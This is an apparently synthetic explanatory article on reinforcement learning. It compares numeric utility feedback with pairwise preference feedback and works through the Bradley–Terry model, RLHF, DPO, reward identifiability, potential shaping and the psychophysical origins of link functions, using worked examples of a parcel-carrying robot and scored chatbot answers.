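# Utility feedback and pairwise preference feedback in reinforcement learning: what each identifies and where they diverge

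## What are utility feedback and preference feedback, and how does an agent learn from each?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a signal about how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to make good results more likely. Utility feedback is a number that measures how good an outcome was, such as a mark, a star rating or the result of an automatic test. Preference feedback is a judgement about which of two outcomes is better, without a measure of how much better. Developers train language models on both, often the same model at different stages. The two signals carry different information about what the agent ought to do.

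### Policies, rewards and returns

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel upstairs. It loses one point every minute and gains ten points on delivery. The stairs always take four minutes. The lift takes one minute on 80% of days, but on the other days it sticks and the delivery takes ten minutes. The points are rewards, and their sum over one delivery (an episode) is the return. The return is 6 by the stairs, 9 by a working lift, and 0 by a lift that sticks. In longer tasks, designers usually discount rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

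A policy is a rule that gives the probability that the agent takes each action. The lift yields 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2 on average and the stairs yield 6, so a robot that takes the lift with probability p has an expected return of 6 + 1.2p. Because this increases with p, the best policy is to take the lift every time. Expected-utility reasoning means giving every outcome a number, weighting the numbers by their probabilities, and choosing the policy with the highest total.

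The robot's best choice depends on the sizes of the returns as well as their order. If the stairs took two minutes, they would return 8. The working lift would still rank first and the stuck lift last, but the stairs would now be the better choice, at 8 against an expected 7.2 for the lift. Information about order alone is ordinal. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which the robot needs because the lift is a gamble. It needs only these relative sizes, because doubling every return or adding five to each is a positive affine transformation and changes no expected-utility choice.

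For a language model, the state is a prompt x and the action is a complete response y. The episode usually ends after that response, so the return is a single reward r(x, y). The policy is the model itself, and π(y | x) is the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x.

### The same outcomes as scores and as choices

Take three answers to a request to explain why the sky is blue, and two possible sets of utilities for them.

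| Response | Utility, first case | Utility, second case |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 3 | 3 |
| B: correct but muddled | 2 | 0.5 |
| C: wrong | 0 | 0 |

A judge who gives scores supplies a number for each of A, B and C. A judge who compares them supplies three verdicts (A over B, B over C, A over C), which can be the same even when the scores differ. Scores determine the comparisons, since the option with the larger number is preferred. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, start from this observation and infer that preferences arguably contain less information than rewards. Recovering scores from comparisons is harder, because "A over B" fits any positive gap between the two scores, whether 1 or 2.5.

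What opens a way back is that people are inconsistent. Ask many judges about the same pair, or one judge many times, and the answers vary, presumably more when the two responses are close. The share of judgements that favour A then carries some information about the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact by assuming that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

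Here σ is the logistic function, which equals one half at zero. It is the model's link function, meaning that it converts a difference in utility into a probability of choice. The constant β sets how strongly that probability depends on the difference in reward.

With β = 1, the gap of 1 between A and B in the first case gives a probability of choosing A of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The gap of 2.5 in the second case gives about 0.92. Conversely, if judges pick A 73% of the time, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

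The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the odds multiply. In the first case, the odds that judges choose A over B are 2.7 to 1, and the odds that they choose B over C are 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The model therefore sets the odds of A over C at 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95, even if nobody has compared those two. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) presents this multiplication of odds as one of the model's foundations, because requiring it of every three items is enough to derive the formula. It is still an assumption about judges, and there are reasons to doubt it.

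Even if the assumption is right, the data don't fully determine the utility scale. The probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so the data fix the utilities only up to an additive constant (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The data don't fix the unit either, because doubling β while halving every reward changes no probability. Practitioners usually set β to 1, as in the formulas below.

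### Identification and shortage of data

A kind of data identifies a quantity if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible value for the quantity. Error from having too few data is a separate problem, and collecting more labels reduces it. With 20 independent comparisons of A and B in the first case, the observed share will typically miss 0.73 by about 0.10. With 2,000, it will typically miss by about 0.01.

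If judges always choose the better response, repeating a comparison of A with B adds no information. Both columns of the table predict exactly the same record, so no number of comparisons can identify the gap. A perfectly reliable judge can therefore be less informative than an erratic one. Wang and colleagues prove that with perfectly reliable judges, even the best policy can be impossible to determine, and that the same can happen when judges sometimes err but the link function is unknown.

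### From comparisons to a policy

If a person or a program can score every response, the agent can learn from the scores directly. It produces responses, receives a score r(x, y) for each, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. Comparisons don't assign a number to each response, so learning from them requires another method, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of RLHF that has become standard for language models. This version starts from a reference policy, π₀, which is a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses.

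**Collecting comparisons.** The developers sample two responses to each prompt from π₀ and ask people which is better. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which Anthropic used for early Claude models. He reports that almost everyone reduces such answers to chosen and rejected before training and stores any ratings separately. The comparisons used for training therefore don't include how strongly people preferred the chosen response.

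**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a final layer with a single output. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. That amounts to minimising the loss

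L(r) = − average over comparisons of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the network gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.95, the loss for that comparison is 0.05. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.05 it is 3.0, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and developers commonly shift them to average zero for each prompt. The network can also score responses that nobody has compared, which matters because the next step generates far more text than people could read.

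**Optimising the policy.** The developers now look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one gives more probability to responses that the old one rarely gave. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the judges saw, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a single high-scoring answer. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses, subtracts the penalty from each score, and adjusts the policy to make the responses that still score well more likely.

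The problem has an exact solution, which is useful to know even though nobody can compute it for a real language model:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that π₀ gives A, B and C a third each and that λ is 1. In the first case of the table the best policy gives them 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. In the second it gives them 0.883, 0.073 and 0.044. The order is the same and the policies differ, so the gaps matter here although there is no unreliable lift in sight. The unit matters too. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, and in the first case either change raises A's share to 0.879. A positive affine transformation is harmless under this objective only if λ grows or shrinks in step with the rewards.

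### Direct preference optimisation

DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. It reads the exact solution in the other direction. If π is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must be

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. It is the same for any two responses to one prompt, though, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the expression into the reward model's loss leaves a loss in terms of the policy alone:

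L(π) = − average of log σ(λ log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − λ log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

(The original paper uses β instead of λ.) The worked example shows that the utility gap can be recovered from the best policy. In the first case, that policy gave A a probability of 0.705 and B 0.259, while the reference policy gave them equal probabilities. The logarithm of 0.705 / 0.259 is about 1, which is the utility gap the example started with.

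DPO then trains by supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model or sampling responses during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks in the wrong order. In the paper's experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so any flaws in that assumption also affect DPO.

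### Where the two signals came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to recover a scale from choices in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He was interested in things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings, which people can rank for excellence but cannot measure directly. He reasoned that an observer's impression of a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, so the proportion of occasions on which one specimen seems better than another gives the distance between them, once someone has picked a zero point and a unit. Thurstone based his scale on the normal curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the logistic version shortly afterwards to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two curves usually give very similar fits. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*,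 traces his own interest to sensory testing, where judging a few samples at a time is easier and limits fatigue. In an example from the 1952 paper, two tasters each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. The pooled fit ranked that diet last, though it was the second taster's favourite.

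*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy. Until then, the field had succeeded mostly on tasks with a well-specified reward, such as a game score, but it is unclear how to write down a reward for a good backflip. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They used comparisons mainly because people seemed to give them more consistently than scores. They fitted a reward network to the choices with the loss given above, adding up predicted rewards over each clip, and trained the agent on those predictions while new comparisons kept arriving. They also assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious.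 On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the results of training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent did well on some but never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

### Where developers use each signal in 2025 and 2026

Utility feedback has since returned to language model training through automatic checks. A program can compare a final mathematical answer with a known one, or run tests on code. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. Its leading example is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers rewarded correct answers in the correct format and obtained long, sophisticated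 reasoning without human preference data. The practitioners' text *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for such rewards because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible.

Often no program can check the output, as when the question is which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. In Lambert's account, developers use preferences when there is no right answer. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) finds RLHF and its variants dominant in instruction-following and safety training, and lists research reports and creative writing among the tasks that still need human evaluation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026)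 attributes a growing reliance on human feedback to the many realistic language tasks that lack a dependable checker. The data need not be enormous. *RRC* (2026) fitted the reward models for its open-ended training experiments to 40,500 labelled preference examples.

A model may need both kinds of feedback. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained only on rule-based rewards tended to mix languages in its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers fixed this by adding supervised and preference-based training after the rule-based stage.

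Developers also convert one signal into the other. In mathematics, they can turn scores into a comparison by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one and labeling the correct one as preferred. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) converts comparisons into scores. It trains a preference model on pairs of items labeled by which one a community received better. The model then compares a policy's outputs with one another, and the results become numerical rewards.

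Developers can also score open-ended tasks with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the developers combine the verdicts into one number. This gives utility feedback without requiring a right answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. The paper also notes that, even in mathematics and code, a correctness check leaves open what else to reward, such as style or a shorter answer, and how much each should count. Someone has to choose these cardinal weights.

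## With unlimited data, what does each signal reveal about the reward?

When two reward functions would produce exactly the same labels, the data can't identify which is the true one. This ambiguity is harmless to a developer who only wants the best policy if both rewards lead to it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on the distinction between harmless and harmful ambiguity, and uses it to compare exact scores, noisy choices and error-free choices.

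### Sorting rewards into groups

The method treats a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns everything that unlimited sampling would yield. For a judge who compares responses without error, the output is a complete ranking of the responses. An algorithm that fits the data perfectly may settle on any reward function that produces the same output as the true one.

A use of the reward is also a function, which takes a reward and returns, for example, the best policy. The ambiguity in the data does not affect that use if all the rewards in a group give the same output.

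When the judge makes no errors, the two sets of utilities for the answers about the sky, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0.5, 0), belong to the same group because they produce the same ranking. That ranking is enough if the developers want only the single best response, since A comes first either way. But the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is different for the two sets, so no algorithm can determine it from the ranking alone.

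The results apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to judges who behave exactly as the model assumes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same two steps to agents with several objectives. It first finds the rewards that would produce the same comparisons, then works out which guarantees still hold when the comparisons can't distinguish between those rewards.

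### Potential shaping

In a task with several steps, designers can move reward from one step to another without changing what the agent ought to do. Let s be a state, a the agent's action and s′ the state that follows. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward n steps later counts γⁿ times as much. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, with zero for any state that ends the episode. Potential shaping turns the reward r into

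r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In effect, the agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. Suppose the parcel robot climbs the stairs in two stages and γ is 1. It loses 2 points on the way to the landing, then loses 2 more and gains 10 for the delivery, so the rewards for the two stages are −2 and 8. If the landing has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of zero, the rewards become −2 + 5 = 3 and 8 − 5 = 3. The return is 6 with or without the potential.

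The potentials of the states in the middle always cancel like this, so shaping changes the return of a whole episode only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the expected return of every policy changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse, that adding a constant to the return of every trajectory from a given state always amounts to potential shaping.

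### What scores and choices leave open

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a fragment is a stretch of one. A transition is a single step from one state to the next. A transition is impossible if the environment never makes it, and unreachable if it is possible but no episode from a starting state includes it. Skalse and colleagues assume that noisy judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns in place of rewards and a known β. The table lists their Theorems 3.7 to 3.12.

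| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy choices between fragments | Any change to impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions | Yes |
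| Error-free choices between fragments | Positive scaling and any change to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zeros at zero | Not always |
| Error-free choices between whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, positive scaling and any change to unreachable transitions; in some environments, more | Not always |
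| Error-free choices between lotteries over trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, positive scaling and any change to unreachable transitions | Yes |

A score for a whole episode can't show how the reward divides between the steps. A score of 6 for the stairs could come from rewards of −2 then 8, or 3 then 3. Noisy choices between whole episodes can't show this either. Their probabilities depend only on differences in return, so adding a constant to every return doesn't change them, and the potential at the start no longer has to be zero. If β is unknown, the choices also can't determine the scale of the reward.

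Noisy choices between fragments reveal more than exact scores for whole episodes, because the judge evaluates smaller pieces. Exact scores for fragments would reveal just as much as the choices. A fragment can be a single step, or even empty. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so a judge prefers a step with reward r to an empty fragment with probability σ(βr). The reward is therefore the log-odds of that preference divided by β. With β = 1, a step that judges prefer to an empty fragment 88% of the time has a reward of about 2.

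The result depends on comparisons between a video clip and no clip at all, which it is hard to imagine a person making. If judges see only clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison, but it can change which choice is best when episodes differ in length. Adding 2 points a minute to the robot's rewards gives returns of 14 for the stairs, 11 for a working lift and 20 for a stuck lift. The lift then averages 12.8, so the stairs are the better choice, although the lift is better under the true reward.

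### When the ambiguity is harmless

Training often stops short of the best policy, so developers may want a reward that ranks all policies correctly, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that exactly three kinds of change preserve the whole ranking. These are potential shaping, positive scaling, and moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping its average reward fixed. For the robot, a working lift returns 9 and a stuck one returns 0, which averages 7.2 if the lift works four times in five. Returns of 6 and 12 would have the same average and rank policies the same way.

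Exact returns, noisy choices and choices between lotteries pass this test because they leave open only shaping, scaling and changes to steps that the agent never takes. Error-free choices between trajectories can fail it because they leave other changes open too. Those other changes can affect which policy is best when actions have uncertain results, but not in a deterministic task, where the best policy produces the top-ranked trajectory.

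### Why noisy choices reveal more than error-free ones

Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and an agent can take either the middle outcome for certain or a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The gamble is the better choice because its average utility is 1.5. A judge who compares the outcomes without error reveals only their order, which also fits utilities of 0, 2.9 and 3. The gamble would then still average 1.5, but the middle outcome would be worth 2.9 and so be the better choice. Wang and colleagues use an even gamble of this kind in Lemma 3 to prove that error-free comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined.

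Bradley–Terry judges with β = 1 would separate the two cases easily:

| Choice | Probability with utilities 0, 1, 3 | Probability with utilities 0, 2.9, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Middle over worst | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Best over worst | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The frequencies also reveal the order, since the better outcome wins more than half the time. So the developers can learn everything from unlimited noisy choices that they would from error-free ones, as well as the sizes of the gaps, which the order alone doesn't reveal.

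This depends on the assumed form of the noise. If a judge picked the worse outcome 10% of the time, however far apart the two outcomes were, the better outcome would win 90% of the time in every row and both columns of the table, and the frequencies would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues say of their own result that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps. Even if judges err less when the gap is wide, developers need to know the link function and need β to stay the same from pair to pair to recover its size. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate the reward from how attentive judges are and what they pick by default. A larger network or more data of the same kind doesn't remove that ambiguity.

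Error-free choices can carry cardinal information if the options combine outcomes, as lotteries do. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge chooses between the middle of three outcomes for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the worst, middle and best outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 3, the judge switches to the gamble when p passes one third. If the utilities are 0, 2.9 and 3, the judge switches at about 0.97. The switching point gives the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theorem builds on this idea to show that preferences between lotteries fix a utility function up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues show that, for returns, such a transformation corresponds to scaling the reward and shaping it with a potential that has the same value at every initial state.

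Adding up rewards over several steps can have a similar effect. In one example, the agent has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. A judge who reports this tie reveals the ratio of the two rewards. In another example, the first step has a positive reward and every later step has a reward of zero. Every trajectory that includes the first step then has the same return, so the ranking is consistent with any positive value for the first reward. How much an error-free ranking of fragments reveals therefore depends on the environment.

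### Which rewards rank language models alike?

When a language model answers a single prompt x, the episode has one step, with x as the starting state and the response as the final action. Potential shaping then subtracts Φ(x) from the reward of every response to x. The judges in the table could compare trajectories from different starting states, so Φ had to be equal at all of them. People who label language model data usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so Φ(x) can differ between prompts.

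Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that offsets of this kind and a change of unit are the only changes that preserve the ranking of policies. Let the value of a policy be its expected reward, summed over prompts:

V(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y).

If some prompts are more common than others, their terms carry more weight, but the argument is the same. Let V′ be the value under a second reward, r′. The two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if

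r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x),

where a is a positive number shared by all prompts and b(x) is an offset that may differ between prompts.

If r′ has this form, then V′(π) = a V(π) + Σₓ b(x), because the probabilities of the responses to each prompt sum to one. The last term is the same for every policy and a is positive, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

For the other direction, suppose that the rankings agree. Then V′ must be an increasing function of V, which we can call f. Take two policies whose values under r are s and t. Mix them by averaging their probabilities for every response, with weights p and 1 − p. The value of the mixture is ps + (1 − p)t under r, and p f(s) + (1 − p) f(t) under r′. Therefore

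f(ps + (1 − p)t) = p f(s) + (1 − p) f(t),

which makes f a straight line with a positive slope a. It follows that V′(π) − a V(π) is the same number for every policy. Now change the policy on one prompt only, by moving all the probability from one response to another. That number can't change, so r′(x, y) − a · r(x, y) must be equal for the two responses. The same holds for any two responses to x, and the common value is b(x).

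Rewards must use the same unit for every prompt because training involves trade-offs between prompts. Suppose a developer can either correct a wrong answer to one prompt, for a gain of 3, or improve the wording of an answer to another, for a gain of 1. The correction is the better choice. If the rewards on the second prompt alone were multiplied by 5, the ranking of responses to each prompt would stay the same, but the wording improvement would be worth 5, so the developer would choose it instead.

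Comparisons within prompts meet the standard if they follow the Bradley–Terry model with one shared β. Pick any response y₀ to prompt x as a reference. Unlimited data give the odds that judges choose each other response over y₀, and the logarithm of those odds is

β r(x, y) − β r(x, y₀).

This is the form the theorem requires, with a = β and b(x) = −β r(x, y₀). A reward model that learned these numbers would rank every policy correctly. If β varied between prompts, a would vary too, and a correct ranking would no longer be guaranteed.

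### What the offset hides

DPO leaves the same offset undetermined. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that when the model class contains the best policy, the reward implied by that policy equals the true reward plus an offset for each prompt. In the first case of the sky example, the true utilities were 3, 2 and 0. DPO's implied rewards, λ log(π / π₀), are 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25, each lower by 2.25. The negative score for the correct but muddled answer doesn't mean the answer is bad. If the true utilities had been −7, −8 and −10, so that all three answers did harm, the comparisons, the trained policy and the implied rewards would have been the same.

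A reward model fitted to comparisons also has this limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading the model's raw score as an absolute utility and suggests checking how well the model predicts new comparisons, how well calibrated it is, and how a model trained on it behaves. Judgements of how much better one response is than another don't supply the missing level either. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. The answers measure the difference between two utilities in dollars, but not how good either response was. A score for each response does supply the level if the judge means the same thing by a given score on every prompt.

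The reward's level matters whenever a system can decline to answer. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that on a hard prompt the highest-scoring response may only be the least bad one. In their experiments, best-of-N sampling returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1.

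Their remedy is to give judges a further option, which is to reject every response on offer. Write C(x) for the utility that a response must exceed for a judge to prefer it to rejection. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to several options, with β = 1, then

ln [P(choose y) / P(reject all)] = r(x, y) − C(x).

If 60% of judges choose a response and 20% reject everything, the score is ln(60/20), or about 1.1, and the response counts as acceptable. If 10% choose it and 70% reject everything, the score is about −1.9. Rho and Lee used this score to stop sampling once an acceptable response appeared and to withhold an answer if none did. When they tuned the system for reliability, it returned 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-N.

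The proportion of rejections now carries information, so developers have to preserve it. If they discarded half the rejections to balance the dataset, every estimated score would rise by ln 2, or 0.69, and some unacceptable responses would pass as acceptable. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but Rho and Lee report that its developers removed those pairs before training.

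This method sets a zero for each prompt but doesn't put different prompts on the same scale. C(x) is the judges' standard for a prompt, and Rho and Lee expect it to be higher for factual questions than for creative ones. A factual answer with a score of 1 may therefore have a higher utility than a story with a score of 2.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses judgments of whether each response clears two fixed thresholds. Because judges differ, the paper models a response's utility as a normal distribution and tries to recover its mean and standard deviation. The share of judges who say a response clears a threshold shows how many standard deviations the mean is above it. Suppose the thresholds are 1 unit apart, and the mean is two standard deviations above the lower one and one above the upper one. Then the standard deviation is 1 unit, and the mean is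 2 units above the lower threshold. If judges apply the thresholds the same way to every prompt, utility levels are comparable across prompts.

### Groups that nobody has compared

The offset is one case of a more general problem. Comparisons determine the gap between two items only if a chain of comparisons connects them, such as A with B and B with C. The gap between A and C is then the sum of the gaps along the chain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of judges who compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code.

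Suppose judges prefer one poem to another 73% of the time, and one program to another 88% of the time. With β = 1, utilities of 1 and 0 for the poems and 2 and 0 for the programs fit these data. The data fit equally well if the programs' utilities are 12 and 10 instead. More comparisons within each group would only make the estimates of the gaps, 1 and 2, more precise. Enough comparisons between one of the poems and one of the programs would determine how far apart the two groups' utilities are.

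How well the comparisons connect depends on the items. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In a chatbot arena, where people compare answers from different language models, the items are the language models. One arena had 130 of them and more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each item is a prompt paired with a response, and it typically takes part in just one comparison. A thousand such items give 500 comparisons and 500 separate groups, so the classical method can't place them on a scale.

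A reward model computes scores from features of the text instead of estimating each item separately, so a comparison of two responses also affects the scores of other responses with similar features. But a feature that both responses share cancels out of the difference between their scores. If poems are only compared with other poems, the data can't determine how much being a poem should add to a score. The network will still give poems and programs scores that look comparable, but the difference in level between them will depend on how the developers built and initialised the network and on whatever other features the two kinds of text share.

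Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt, and they argue for comparisons across prompts. These would determine the reward offsets between prompts, provided that judges have some standard for ranking a good poem against a good program. A developer who only wants to train a model on a fixed set of prompts doesn't need the offsets, because they don't affect the ranking of policies. They matter when an agent chooses between two tasks, because the choice depends on the difference in reward level between them.

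### Using the reward in a different environment

Developers often learn a reward in one setting and use it in another, for instance when they train a robot in simulation. An ambiguity that was harmless in the first setting can then become harmful. Suppose a robot can take the stairs, which always return 6, or a lift that sticks on one day in five. If the lift returns 9 when it works and 0 when it sticks, its average return is 7.2. The average is also 7.2 if the lift returns 6 when it works and 12 when it sticks, so the robot should take the lift in either case. In a building where the lift sticks every other day, the first pair of returns averages 4.5 and the second averages 9, so the robot should take the stairs under the first pair and the lift under the second.

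Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that the error has no limit. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average you choose, some reward in the same group gives the action that average there. For the lift, the two returns must average 7.2 in the old building and the chosen number in the new one. These two equations always have a solution because the probabilities differ.

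The theorem applies to any signal that depends only on the average results of actions. Expert demonstrations are an example, since an expert who takes the lift shows that the lift is better on average but not what each result is worth. Scores can have the same problem if the judge rates the decision to take the lift rather than the delivery that followed.

Noisy choices between completed deliveries avoid it, because they reveal the gap of 9 between a working lift and a stuck one. They still leave potential shaping undetermined, but *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that shaping remains harmless when the environment's dynamics change, since it only adds a constant that depends on the starting state. The discount factor must stay the same, because the shaping formula includes it. Unreachable transitions are the greater danger. If no robot could get onto the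 roof in the first building, the data don't constrain the reward for going there, and the robot may be able to reach the roof in the second building.

Designers can rule out the problem with averages by making the reward depend only on the state and the action, so that reward can't be shifted between the possible outcomes of an action. But this helps only if the true reward has that form. The true reward for taking the lift also depends on what happens next, and a fixed reward of 7.2 would send the robot to the lift in the second building, where the true average is 4.5.

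For a language model, the equivalent of an unreachable transition is a kind of response that the comparisons never covered. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a dataset in which every rejected response is obviously bad. A reward model may learn from it when to refuse and how to format an answer, but not how to recognise a subtle falsehood. As training improves the policy's responses, it will more often choose between answers that differ in such subtle ways.

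## When does the frequency of a choice measure the strength of a preference?

Recovering utilities from choice frequencies requires a link function, F, that is the same for every pair and that the developer knows:

P(A chosen over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)),

where F equals one half when the gap is zero and rises as the gap widens. In the Bradley–Terry model, F(z) = σ(βz). Either requirement can fail without the other.

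### Origins of the link function

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Since Gustav Fechner's work in 1860, psychophysicists have built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference between two stimuli. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, cite an adage from the field that differences noticed equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Thurstone extended the method to qualities with no physical measure.

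There is good evidence that F increases. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) report that people make fewer errors as stimuli grow further apart, and call this perhaps one of the most robust findings in psychology. They also cite a 1951 gambling experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who treated bets that a person accepted about half the time as points of indifference and estimated utilities from them. In the remaining bets, people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often as the gap in utility widened.

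To derive the exact shape of F, suppose further that a judge's impression of each option is its utility plus random noise, and that the judge picks the option that makes the better impression. Normally distributed noise produces Thurstone's normal curve, which economists call the probit model. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, produces the logistic curve, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. If the logistic distribution has scale s, then β = 1/s, so a large β means little noise.

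The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logistic curve from a different assumption in 1959. His choice axiom, as Fang and colleagues describe it, is that the relative likelihood of choosing one object over another doesn't depend on which other objects are available. Suppose people choosing from A, B and C pick A six times as often as C and B twice as often as C. By the axiom, they pick A over B with probability 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75 when C is absent. Each option therefore has a weight, here 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. If an option's utility r is the logarithm of its weight, the probability of picking A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)).

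The axiom is doubtful when options are similar. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If an identical blue bus starts running, the axiom predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, even though the new bus gives them no reason to drive less. Neither derivation shows that people who compare chatbot answers follow a logistic curve.

### How a rich set of options can replace a known link

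In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu proved, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, that frequencies can determine utilities even if nobody knows the link function. Write P(A, B) for the probability that a judge chooses A over B. Davidson and Marschak state his conditions as follows:

- If P(B, A) ≤ q ≤ P(C, A), then some option D has P(D, A) = q exactly.
- If P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D), then P(A, C) ≥ P(B, D).
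- P(A, C) varies continuously with P(A, B) and P(B, C).

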